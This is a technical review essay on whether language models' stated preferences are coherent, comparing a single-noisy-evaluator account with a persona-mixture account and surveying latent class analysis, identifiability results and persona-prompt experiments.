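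The study's criteria make the models look less coherent than they may be. One small reversal could make a curve count as unstable, and sampling makes such reversals likely. If a model's true rate of choosing 3 fell from 54% at one level to 46% at the next, the observed rate would rise instead nearly a fifth of the time. GPT-4o's response to restrictions on its capabilities varied by 90 percentage points across the levels, but the study still called it unstable and its trade-off weak. The absence of a trade-off is not incoherent either, because the prompt told the models to maximise their points, and a model that always chose 3 was following that instruction consistently.

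Chetvergov and colleagues found evidence that some preferences carry over from one kind of question to another. They gave 35 configurations 5,144 situations, such as everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote its own response. In the 17 configurations with usable data, the model chose the response it had rated higher in a median of 73% of pairs, counting ties as half. The relationship between ratings and choices was positive in all 17 and met every reliability criterion in ten. If the models had made up a new preference for each question, their ratings should not have predicted their choices.

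The models' preferences carried over only partly between ratings, choices and free answers. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons. When GLM-4.7 wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. Across models, the ranking of ten broad values correlated at 0.73 between ratings and choices, but at only 0.43 between ratings and free answers. The 0.43 figure is less certain because other language models had to infer the values from the text, and the main scoring method found none in almost half of the answers.

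Models also tended to choose their own earlier answer over alternatives researchers wrote. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the alternative) to 1 (always choosing their own answer), the median was 0.79. This could reflect a stable preference, but the models' own answers may also have suited the situations better.

### Discrepancies that averaging can't remove

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* provides the clearest evidence against the simple versions of both accounts. The prompt described a person's preferences. For some questions, the model estimated the highest price that person would pay for one item, such as a hotel room. For others, it saw two offers with listed prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

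Suppose the model says that room A is worth $200 to the person and room B is worth $260. If both rooms cost $150, it should also say that room B could cost $60 more before the person stopped preferring it. The study divides each answer into three parts:

answer = value implied by the best-fitting utilities + persistent discrepancy + random error.

To separate the random error from the persistent discrepancy, the researchers asked each of 300 questions 15 times in separate conversations. Averaging the repeated answers reduces only the random error.

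Neither a single evaluator whose errors average to zero nor a fixed mixture of personas with consistent dollar values would produce a persistent discrepancy. Even if the model imagined a different person each time, the average difference between the two rooms' values would still equal the difference between their average values. Persistent discrepancies are therefore evidence against both accounts unless the form of the question changes the valuation or the persona weights.

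The researchers divided the questions into nine groups. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had significant discrepancies in all nine groups, while Qwen 3.6 27B had them in four. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13%.

The study also checked consistency within one kind of question. The price difference between offers A and C should equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Models failed this test in 6% to 69% of cases, and every model failed it less often than the comparison between the two kinds of question. We would expect this if the form of the question helps construct the preference. But the models were estimating dollar amounts for someone else, so the same discrepancies may not appear when they make their own choices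 between outcomes.

### Must a next-word predictor be intransitive?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that incoherence follows from how language models select each word. He assumes that an ideally rational model's probabilities would be semantically coherent, meaning they reflect what the sentences say. Its answers when comparing A with B, B with C, and A with C would then all come from one set of probabilities for the possible rankings.

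He gives this example:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The model gives a probability of 0.6 to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it always selects the most probable answer, its choices form a cycle. The calculation is the same as for a mixture of personas at temperature 0, although Goldstein's account doesn't require the rankings to belong to personas. If the model samples its answers instead, two rankings can be enough to produce a cycle across separate conversations. With the rankings A > B > C and B > C > A, for example, it could choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

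The weakest premise in Goldstein's argument is that spreading probability over enough rankings guarantees a cycle when the model selects the most probable answer. Thurstone's evaluator is a counterexample. It is semantically coherent and gives some probability to every ranking, yet its more probable choices always follow the order of the mean utilities. A cycle requires a particular distribution of rankings, which next-word prediction does not guarantee.

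His assumption that the probabilities must remain spread out is also questionable. He argues that a model trained to predict varied text will remain uncertain about preferences, and he treats post-training as irrelevant. But post-training rewards some answers over others, which could make a model nearly certain of its choice. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking more often than not, so cycles are common but not inevitable.

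Goldstein suggests that people might one day use money pumps to take resources from a rogue AI. He recognises an important exception to his argument for questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, a model can read its earlier choices and make later ones agree with them. He proposes that each context might therefore have its own agent, whose preferences become more settled as the conversation continues, even if the underlying model has no stable preferences. If so, a model's choices should be more consistent within a conversation than between conversations.

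## Latent class analysis of many choices made in one context

If each context has its own agent, as Goldstein suggests, a model's choices within one context should be consistent with each other. Win rates can't test this, because they pool answers from many contexts without recording which answers came from the same one. Latent class analysis is a statistical method that uses this information to infer hidden groups, or classes, from which answers tend to occur together. A pollster might use it to look for voting blocs among people who filled in the same questionnaire. Here each context takes the place of a person, and the classes would be personas.

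### How the method works

If a model answers J questions in one context, and its answers come from a mixture of personas, the probability of a particular set of answers is

P(a₁, …, a_J) = Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ Pₖ(aⱼ),

where πₖ is the weight of persona k and Pₖ(aⱼ) is the probability that persona k gives answer aⱼ to question j. Multiplying the probabilities assumes local independence, which means that once we know which persona is answering, one answer tells us nothing about another. Any link between the answers then comes from our not knowing the persona.

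Suppose a model chooses between a kayak and a parrot, and then between a sailing lesson and a birdwatching trip. A boat lover picks the boat option with probability 0.9 on each question, a bird lover picks it with probability 0.1, and the two personas are equally likely. Each question alone shows a win rate of 50%. But both answers favour boats with probability

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41,

against 0.25 if the answers were independent. The model gives one boat answer and one bird answer in only 18% of conversations, instead of half of them.

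If a conversation contains two boat answers, the probability that the boat lover wrote them is 0.405/0.41, or 99%, by Bayes' rule. The chance of a boat answer to a third question of the same kind is then 89%, although the model chooses boats half the time overall.

In practice the researcher knows neither the weights nor the personas' preferences. Expectation–maximisation estimates both by alternating between two steps. The expectation step uses the current guesses to calculate the probability that persona k wrote conversation i:

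rᵢₖ = πₖ Πⱼ Pₖ(aᵢⱼ) / Σₗ πₗ Πⱼ Pₗ(aᵢⱼ).

The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractional memberships. The new weight of persona k is the average of rᵢₖ over all conversations. The persona's new probability of choosing a boat on question j is the share of boat answers to that question, with each conversation counted in proportion to rᵢₖ.

With three boat-or-bird questions per conversation, and first guesses that one persona chooses the boat with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, the estimate for the boat lover rises to 0.71 after one round, and then to 0.84, 0.89 and 0.90. If both guesses were 0.5, the estimates would never change, because every conversation would be assigned equally to both personas. The procedure can also settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so researchers run it from many different starting guesses.

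### Choosing the number of classes

More classes always fit the data at least as well, so the researcher has to decide when an extra class is worth having. One common rule is to minimise the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = −2L + m ln N,

where L is the logarithm of the likelihood, m is the number of parameters and N is the number of conversations. With three two-option questions, one class has three parameters and two classes have seven. In the boat example, 100 conversations would lower −2L by about 101 when the researcher moves from one class to two, while the four extra parameters would add only 18. Two classes win easily.

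The range of class counts compared matters as much as the criterion for choosing among them. *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models through the Lens of Social Worldview* (2025) uses this criterion to sort language models into types by their social attitudes. It compared only solutions with two to six types, so it could not have found that one type fit best. A test of the persona-mixture account has to include a one-class model among the candidates.

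Another check is how well the fitted classes predict held-out conversations. A stricter check is to infer the persona in a new conversation from the answers to half of the questions, then predict the answers to the rest. Classes that fit well but predict these answers poorly are of little use as personas.

Personas that differ only slightly are much harder to find. If the two personas chose boats with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, both answers would favour boats in 26% of conversations instead of 25%. With two questions per conversation, it would take about 4,900 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Asking more questions in each conversation makes the personas much easier to detect. With 20 questions, the number of boat answers per conversation would have a variance of 8.8, compared with 5 if the answers were independent.

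### How many questions are enough

A researcher can use two questions to detect that answers are linked, but not to identify the personas. The four combinations of answers give three independent proportions, while a mixture of two personas has five parameters. In the example, a different pair of equally likely personas produces exactly the same proportions: one always chooses the kayak and chooses the sailing lesson with probability 0.82, and the other never chooses the kayak and chooses the sailing lesson with probability 0.18.

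A third question can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose its answers fit the original boat lover and bird lover, so that for any two of the three questions, both answers favour boats in 41% of conversations. The alternative personas can match that figure for either pair that includes the kayak question, but they would then give boat answers to both of the other two questions in only 35% of conversations.

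Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, prove a general version. With k classes and questions with two possible answers, 2⌈log₂ k⌉ + 1 questions are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is three questions for two personas, five for three or four, and seven for five to eight. The theorem assumes the number of classes is known, and the class labels remain arbitrary.

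It also establishes "generic" identifiability, which allows exceptions that randomly drawn parameters would avoid with probability 1. The exceptions include personas that answer every question the same way as each other, because no amount of data could then show how much weight each one has. With limited data, personas that are merely similar cause nearly the same problem.

Counting parameters isn't a safe substitute for a theorem about whether they can be recovered. Allman and colleagues cite an example with three classes and four two-option questions. The model has 14 parameters and the data have 15 independent proportions, but the set of proportions the model can produce has only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of parameters fit equally well.

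If personas switch during a conversation, local independence fails, because answers close together are more alike than answers far apart. A hidden Markov model handles this by letting the persona change between questions with fixed probabilities. For k personas and two-option answers, Allman and colleagues show that 2k − 1 consecutive answers are generically enough to identify the model, which is three answers for two personas and five for three. Their result requires each persona to have the same answer probabilities at every step, so a researcher would have to ask closely comparable questions throughout.

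### Recovering personas from rankings and win rates

Most existing data on model preferences are win rates, and sometimes rankings, rather than joint answers of this kind. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe mixtures fitted to such data as "notoriously difficult to analyze" in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, and the published results can seem to contradict one another.

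Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, consider respondents who each rank the same m outcomes in full. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. It draws the top outcome with probability proportional to exp(θ), then the next from those that remain, and so on. They prove that the parameters of a mixture of k ≥ 2 such models are not identifiable if m ≤ 2k − 1. A mixture of two is identifiable with four or more outcomes, and they conjecture that 2k outcomes are enough for larger mixtures.

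Mixtures with many more components can be identified if the researcher accepts rare exceptions. When there are at least six outcomes (m ≥ 6), a mixture of k components is generically identifiable for any k up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. The limit is two components for six outcomes, six for eight and 24 for ten. Zhao and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of an Irish election that fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Neither of their identifiability results covers that case, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

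Win rates contain less information than rankings because they don't show how one comparison is connected with another. Even so, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry components is generically identifiable from win rates alone if there are at least five outcomes. Four outcomes are too few because they give only six win rates for the mixture's seven parameters, while five outcomes give ten win rates for nine parameters. Four outcomes are enough if the data are full rankings from two Plackett–Luce components, or choices of the best of three outcomes.

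Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *MoPLEx*, which presents a method for training language models on rankings from people who disagree. They restate the result that a mixture of k components can't be recovered from rankings of m responses when m ≤ 2k − 1, and apply it to comparisons of two responses. For two components, 2k − 1 is 3, so the result appears to rule out recovering even two components from pairs. In a test on artificial data with three and four groups, a small model trained on pairs sorted the answers into groups no better than chance.

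The two results concern different data. With only two outcomes, there is a single win rate, which no method can divide between two personas. With five outcomes, there are ten win rates, and the same five scores determine a persona's contribution to all ten. Those shared scores make recovery possible in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which covers only two components and so doesn't conflict with failures at three and four components.

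The artificial test also measured how well each answer could be matched to the group it came from, which is harder than recovering parameters. One choice between two options has only two possible values, so it could not reliably sort answers into three groups even if the researcher knew the groups' preferences exactly. Longer rankings recovered the groups in the test. Li and colleagues also prove that k components are identifiable from rankings of the top m outcomes from a longer list, provided that m is at least 2, the list contains at least k outcomes beyond those m, and those extra outcomes have different scores within every component.

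Perfectly consistent personas complicate the positive result on win rates, because different mixtures of them can produce the same win rates. Li and colleagues give an example with four responses, which can be restated with a kayak, a parrot, a boat mug and a bird mug. Every persona ranks the kayak and the parrot above both mugs. The boat lover prefers the kayak to the parrot and the boat mug to the bird mug, and the bird lover has both preferences reversed. With equal weights, the kayak and the parrot each win half the time against each other, and so do the two mugs. But an equal mixture of two odder personas would produce the same win rates, if one preferred the kayak and the bird mug and the other preferred the parrot and the boat mug. Even rankings of any three of the items would not distinguish the two mixtures.

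Zhang and colleagues' theorem avoids this case because Bradley–Terry components always make some errors. But as those errors become rarer, the two explanations predict nearly identical win rates, and telling them apart takes more and more data. Win rates are therefore worst at revealing a mixture of personas when each persona chooses most consistently. With joint answers, the researcher can settle the matter just by checking whether the model chooses the boat mug in the same contexts in which it chooses the kayak.

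These limits affect how to interpret the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted to win rates for 50 items. Fifty items give 1,225 win rates, far more than the roughly 250 parameters of a five-component mixture, but no theorem described here guarantees recovery of more than two components from such data. Their simulations, which recovered up to four components well, are better evidence that the method can recover more than two. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from a single ranking whose errors are correlated across comparisons.

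### A test that branches from one opening

Latent class analysis is harder to run on a language model than on people, because a person remains the same person from one question to the next. If a researcher asks each question in a new conversation, no persona carries over between answers, so the answers are independent. If the model answered sometimes as a boat lover and sometimes as a bird lover, and favoured boats 25% of the time overall, latent class analysis would still find a single class.

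Asking the questions in sequence creates the opposite problem. Suppose a single evaluator has no preference between boats and birds. On the second question it repeats the theme of its first answer with probability 0.64, and otherwise picks at random. Both answers favour boats with probability

0.5 × (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5) = 0.41,

exactly as with the two personas.

A branching design avoids both problems. The researcher has the model write an opening passage at temperature 1, such as two paragraphs describing a town, then asks each question in a separate copy of that context. No branch contains another branch's answer, so the model can't copy it. All the branches share the opening, so if the opening has made one persona more likely, the effect should appear in all of them. The researcher repeats this with many openings and treats each opening as one respondent.

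A thousand openings with 20 questions each, each asked in both orders, would require 40,000 short answers. Song and colleagues collected 60,000 in their study of Llama models choosing between gambles, so a test of this size is feasible.

The opening has to be long enough to affect the weights. If half of the openings raise the boat lover's weight to 0.7 and the other half lower it to 0.3, the model chooses boats with probability 0.66 after some openings and 0.34 after others. Both answers then favour boats 28% of the time, not 41%. If the openings don't change the weights at all, the figure is 25%, and the test can't detect the mixture. The researcher should therefore compare openings of different lengths. On the persona-mixture account, the probability after each opening should move closer to that of a single persona as the openings get longer.

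An opening can also affect choices through its subject. A passage about a river might make the model choose the kayak without making a boat-loving persona more likely. Asking about subjects unrelated to the passage reduces this risk. The researcher can also attribute the same passage to someone else and ask the questions again. The subject's effect should remain, but any persona effect should weaken because the passage is now weaker evidence about the character who is answering.

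A fixed option order can make a model's answers agree even when it has no preference between the options. Suppose the boat is always Option A, and the model answers "A" with probability 0.9 after half the openings and 0.1 after the other half. Both answers will then favour boats 41% of the time. Randomising the order separately in each branch brings this down to 25%.

Wording should vary between the branches of one opening as well as between openings. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) gave each simulated survey respondent one randomly chosen style of instruction for all 100 questions. That suited their purpose, but in a latent class test it could split the contexts into classes that reflect the wording. Researchers can check the method by shuffling the answers to each question among the openings. This preserves every win rate but breaks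 the links between answers from the same opening, so any classes the method still finds are artefacts.

The researcher could also define the personas before looking for them. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) does this for human respondents, using a language model to generate a fixed set of personas with known answer probabilities and then updating the probability of each persona as a respondent answers. In the branching test, persona prompts could supply the answer probabilities, leaving only the weights to estimate. If the prompted boat lover and bird lover chose boats with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, an overall win rate of 50% would imply equal weights. The figure of 41% would then be a testable prediction, provided that the openings were long enough to settle which persona was answering. However, the set may omit the personas that the model adopts.

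### Classes or a continuum

Links between answers could come from a small number of personas, or from a single evaluator whose liking for boats varies smoothly from one opening to the next. Psychologists describe this kind of variation with a continuous trait. Let t be the evaluator's liking for boats after a given opening, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the probability of a boat answer be Φ(2.33t). Each question then has a win rate of 50%, and any two answers both favour boats 41% of the time. Any three answers all favour boats 36.5% of the time, the same rate as with the two personas.

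The two explanations come apart with a fourth question:

| Boat answers out of four | Two personas | Continuous trait | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or all | 65.6% | 67.3% | 12.5% |
| One or three | 29.5% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Two | 4.9% | 9.8% | 37.5% |

Even splits are twice as common with the continuous trait, because after some openings the evaluator is nearly indifferent. Latent class analysis could account for this by adding a third class that likes boats and birds equally, and then further classes in between. The fit would be good, and the researcher might report four personas when there was only one evaluator whose taste varied. She should therefore also fit continuous models with one and two traits, and compare their predictions with those of the class models for openings she left out of the fitting.

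Smooth variation doesn't rule out personas either. An opening may give the boat lover a weight of 0.55, 0.7 or any other value, so even two sharply defined personas can produce a continuum of win rates. One way to tell personas from a continuous trait is to read the label probabilities directly. With two personas, the probabilities after each opening are a weighted average of the same two sets of probabilities, one for each persona. If the researcher plots the probability of choosing the kayak against the probability of choosing the sailing lesson, with one point per opening, the points should lie on a straight line between the two personas' points. A continuous trait generally produces a curve if the questions differ in how strongly the trait affects them or in their overall win rates.

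### The evidence so far

No published study appears to have applied latent class analysis to several choices that one language model made in the same context without a persona prompt. The closest work is Chawla and colleagues' research on mixtures of rankings. Their mixture model draws a new component for every comparison, so it doesn't test whether the component that produces one choice also produces the next.

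Some of the language models' components don't look like characters. One component of Google's Gemma 3 12B spared a pregnant woman but sacrificed a child in a stroller, and the researchers could not clearly interpret it. When they fitted the same mixture to people's answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas, two of the components were recognisable moral outlooks. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense. Collecting many answers in each context would help, because an odd component that reappeared across many questions in the same contexts would be harder to dismiss as an artefact of the fitting.

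Two other studies did examine whole sets of answers. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen and colleagues compared models' values with people's using a questionnaire with 57 descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values, such as caring for others or having power over them. The model rated how much each person was like it on a scale from 1 to 6. It answered all 57 items in one session, and they ran 300 sessions with each of five types of prompt.

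People who rate one value highly tend to rate related values highly and opposing values low. Psychologists can therefore plot values on a map, placing those that go together close to each other. In people, the points form a rough circle. Rozen and colleagues drew the same kind of map from each model's sessions and measured its distance from the human one, with 0 meaning a perfect match. At a temperature of 0.7, the distances ranged from 0.44 to 0.88 with a plain prompt. They fell to between 0.10 and 0.22 when each prompt told the model to answer as a person with one particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws.

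The plain-prompt result counts against a mixture of coherent human-like personas. If a different persona had answered in each session, answers should have differed between sessions and been consistent within each one. Instead, the answers varied little between sessions, and models gave inconsistent ratings to descriptions that measured the same value. GPT-4 ranked obedience to rules first and caring for close others eighteenth, while people on average ranked them sixteenth and first. The map is also less reliable because it rests on correlations between answers that hardly changed.

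The value prompts show that a model can sustain a persona over many questions. A prompt that named one value also raised the ratings of neighbouring values on the circle and lowered those of distant ones, although it didn't mention them. The models could read their earlier ratings as they answered, but two of them gave similar results when they received the descriptions one at a time.

Kumagae and Kaneko studied "silicon samples", in which a language model answers a survey as a person with a given age, sex or other attributes. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, on 100 questions from each of two American surveys. Each model received one question at a time, along with up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

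They treated each person's 100 answers as a point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. Their score is the 95th percentile of these distances divided by the same percentile for distances between real people. A score of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as another human sample would. The models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the American National Election Studies.

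Drawing every answer independently from the human proportions did better, with scores of 1.16 and 1.25, although it ignores all links between a person's answers. The models did worse partly because they got the proportions wrong on individual questions. After the researchers corrected those proportions, all six models beat independent sampling, so the links between their answers carried some information about real people.

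A latent class model with two classes, fitted to the human answers, scored 1.11 and 1.14. A Gaussian copula, which lets people vary continuously and reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions, did better still, at 1.04 and 1.09. Two classes are therefore too crude to describe how Americans' opinions are correlated. The comparison doesn't show that a continuum is better than classes in general, because the researchers tried only two classes, while the copula can use up to 4,950 correlations.

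Every model scored better on both surveys when it was shown all of the simulated person's earlier answers instead of at most three. This could happen because the persona becomes more definite as the text accumulates, or because a model with no settled persona makes each new answer agree with the ones it can read. Separating these explanations would require branches that share an opening but not their answers.

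## Experiments that assign the model a persona

Researchers can assign a model a persona, instead of inferring one from its answers, by putting a description such as "You are Joe Biden" before the forced choice. They can then compare the model's answers with its default choices, made without a persona prompt.

### What each account predicts

If the model's default choices pool several personas, assigning it one persona should make it contradict itself less, because this removes the disagreement between personas. For example, the three personas whose pooled choices form a cycle never produce one individually. Each default win rate should also be a weighted average of the personas' win rates, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them.

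If there is only one evaluator, a persona prompt should change its utilities but leave its noise about the same. This is hard to check because win rates depend only on the size of the utility gaps relative to the noise. The evaluator with mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 gives answers that form a cycle about 10% of the time. Doubling its utility gaps would cut this to 0.8%, and halving its noise would have exactly the same effect on every win rate. A drop in contradictions under a persona prompt is therefore consistent with both a single noisy evaluator and a mixture of personas.

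Cycles among the majority choices are more informative, because normally distributed noise can't produce them. If the default choices contain such a cycle, every persona prompt removes it, and a weighted average of the personas' choices reproduces it, the result would be hard to explain with a single evaluator.

### Criteria and characters

These experiments are hard to interpret because a persona prompt also gives the model a rule for choosing. For example, telling a model that it is a bird lover implies that it should choose whatever is better for birds. Any evaluator that follows one clear rule will contradict itself less, whether or not its earlier answers came from several personas.

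In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between hotel rooms for a user in 240 dilemmas. The rooms differed in price and in six features, such as the view and access to the hotel club. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices and divided the weight on each feature by the weight on price. This gives the model's willingness to pay for the feature, which is the price increase that would exactly cancel out its benefit.

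In one condition, the prompt described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Gemini then chose the cheaper room every time, and the other two models did so in more than 95% of dilemmas. Choices that always favor the lower price can't form a cycle. The model was still an assistant choosing for someone else, so a criterion was enough to make its choices almost perfectly consistent without giving it a new persona.

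In another condition, the user was a business traveller whose company was paying. GPT-4o's willingness to pay for club access rose from about HK$1,350 to HK$12,730, and Gemini's from about HK$850 to HK$92,560, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The figures are probably this high because price had almost no effect on the models' choices. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the weight on price, so a weight close to zero gives a huge result. The increases are therefore poor evidence that the models valued club access much more.

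Reusens and colleagues assume the single-evaluator account, so their study can't test whether the default choices pool several personas. They considered a mixed logit model, which allows different choosers to have different weights, but rejected it on the grounds that variation in the answers of one language model with one prompt is sampling noise.

A stated criterion doesn't always help this much. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo compared pairs of answers written by other models. Giving it a checklist made its judgments only slightly more transitive, perhaps because the automatically written checklists missed subtle differences between the answers. Asking it to reason step by step made its judgments less transitive when the instructions were ambiguous. A fair comparison should therefore use the same reasoning setting with and without a persona.

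Several other controls would help to separate the character from the criterion:

- **A criterion without a character.** One prompt could say "You are a bird lover" and another "Choose the option that is better for birds." If both reduce contradictions equally, the character adds nothing.
- **Questions that the description doesn't settle.** A bird lover's taste in music should also become more consistent if the prompt has selected a whole character, but the rule about birds is no help there.
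- **Neutral text of equal length.** Length can matter in itself. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the description of the hotel club, the models' willingness to pay for it fell by about half.
- **Several descriptions of the same persona.** *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that small changes to a prompt affected how consistent a model's comparisons were, as well as which options won. A difference between one persona prompt and one default prompt could therefore come from the wording.

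### Consistency with and without a persona

The best-controlled comparison of how consistently a model repeats its decisions under different personas comes from medicine. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department in which seven language model agents discussed 20 real cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The agents' reports on each case were identical in every run. The experiment changed only the prompts for the chair, who made the final decision, and the chair's deputy. The chair either had no persona or was autocratic, avoidant or consultative, and each version decided each case three times.

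Without a persona, the chair made the same decision all three times in 50% of cases. This rose to 85% for the autocratic chair and 90% for the avoidant one. The increase does not strongly support the persona-mixture account, because the autocratic chair chose to operate immediately in 93% of runs and the avoidant chair in only 2%, and a chair that almost always gives the same answer will agree with itself whatever the case. Decisions drawn at random in the same overall proportions would have agreed all three times in 81% of cases for the autocratic chair, 86% for the avoidant one and 25% for the chair without a persona. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.31 without a persona, 0.20 for the autocratic chair and 0.31 for the avoidant one.

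These results fit a single evaluator with a lower threshold for operating when it is assigned the autocratic persona. The autocratic chair's decisions varied between runs only on the three cases in which the chair without a persona never operated immediately. We would expect a lower threshold to make the decision close in those cases.

The study also compared two ways of writing each persona. One gave rules of conduct, such as deciding quickly and rejecting objections. The other described only the chair's personality, for instance that its self-esteem depended on being right. Without a persona, the first two runs of a case disagreed 40% of the time. For the avoidant chair, the figure was 5% with rules but 35% with personality alone, and for the autocratic chair it was 15% and 25%. Much of the gain in raw agreement seems to have come from the rules, but there were only 20 cases, so a change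 in one case moves a figure by five percentage points.

Chawla and colleagues provide indirect evidence about transitivity. They used eight combinations of wording and order for the jokes, four of which told the model that it was a professional comedian. If the role had removed a mixture of tastes, the excess violations of strong transitivity should have been much smaller in those four. But in each of the seven models, the smallest of the eight figures was at most about 22% below the median. The result may be weak evidence about more specific personas, since comedians disagree about what is funny.

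Long tasks leave more room for variation. *THEATRON* (2026) tested whether personas persist by having models make a series of decisions about stocks. A simple persona prompt significantly changed the models' actions from the default in all 24 comparisons, and their returns in 21. Even so, returns often varied widely between runs with the same persona, and adding an example or asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably make the behaviour more stable. A single evaluator would behave like this if the persona changed its utilities but not its noise, but so would a mixture if a short description fits many different characters.

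### Simulated politicians and software logs

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues show how far a persona prompt can move a model's utilities. They told a model that it was a particular politician, asked it their usual forced-choice questions and fitted utilities to the answers. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's, but only 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's.

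Both accounts predict such differences. The comparison covers only the utilities, so it doesn't show whether the model contradicts itself less when simulating a politician than it does by default.

In the same paper, the researchers tested whether the default values drift as the context grows. They inserted the questions at ten points in long software engineering logs and tracked the mean utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes. GPT-4o mini's utilities barely moved, with trends between −0.06 and 0.07. One of the researchers commented that different personas change a model's values, as expected, but the values are quite stable within the default persona.

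This stability is evidence against a persona mixture whose weights shift with any change of context. It is weaker evidence against a mixture with fixed weights, whose average choices would be just as stable. Software logs also contain little that would make a model favour one set of values over another, so a long political discussion with an opinionated user would be a harder test.

### Fitting preferences and errors together

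Researchers need to estimate a model's utilities and noise together to test whether a persona changes one or both. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, estimates both in three games. In a public goods game, players contribute tokens that earn more for the group than for the contributor. In a collective-risk dilemma, they contribute to avoid a possible loss. In a common-pool resource dilemma, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

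The players were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, each paired with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed. The study gives a model's utility for an outcome, up to a constant factor, as

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weight m is for money, q for equality and e for the environment, while a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. Leaving out some details, the probability of an action k is

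P(k) = (1 − ε) exp(βQ(k)) / Σⱼ exp(βQ(j)) + ε/n.

Here Q(k) is the action's expected utility and n is the number of available actions. A higher β means the model follows its utilities more closely, and ε is the chance that it picks at random. The full version also allows for short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the last action.

The researchers wrote 24 prompts that assigned different priorities, and compared the fitted preferences with the assigned ones for the 23 prompts that had a definite target. The correlation was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma. In a separate set of one-off choice tasks, it was 0.83.

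The models followed their personas' broad priorities better than the exact weights they were assigned. Personas with assigned money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 had almost the same average weight in the games, 0.47 and 0.48. When the models were prompted to care only about the environment, their fitted weight on it should have been 1, but it was 0.98 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

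Errors alone don't explain these departures. The researchers fitted the model to some scenarios and used it to predict choices in others. In all three games and on every measure, it predicted better when they estimated both preferences and errors than when they assumed the assigned preferences and estimated only the errors. A model fitted to one game also usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a model that assumed perfect planning with the assigned preferences.

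Persona prompts that assigned priorities made the models' concern for a partner's earnings more consistent between choice tasks and games. Without a persona prompt, the models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in the choice tasks, but almost none in the games. When the prompt assigned no concern for the partner's earnings, the average partner share was 0.01 in the choice tasks and 0.05 in the games. When it assigned concern only for the partner's earnings, the average share was 0.96 in the choice tasks and 0.93 in the games.

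The prompts may have removed a mixture in which a generous persona had dominated the choice tasks and a selfish one the games. However, they describe criteria rather than characters. One begins, "You care about the material consequences of your decisions for yourself." A single evaluator could also have become more consistent just because the prompts specified a criterion. Each persona had only one wording, so the effect of the persona can't be separated from the effect of the wording.

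Comparing the study's β and ε with and without a persona could provide a more direct test. Doubling every utility and halving β would leave all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the researchers fix the scale by making the sizes of m, q and e add up to 1, which allows the comparison. The main results cover preferences and prediction, but not this comparison. The researchers also caution that fitting preferences and errors together may not separate them uniquely.

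### Why being able to adopt a persona isn't enough

A model that can answer as Bernie Sanders when told to may never do so otherwise. In the mixture formula, persona prompts help to estimate Pₖ, the choices that persona k makes. They provide no information about πₖ, the persona's weight when the prompt assigns no persona, which could be zero.

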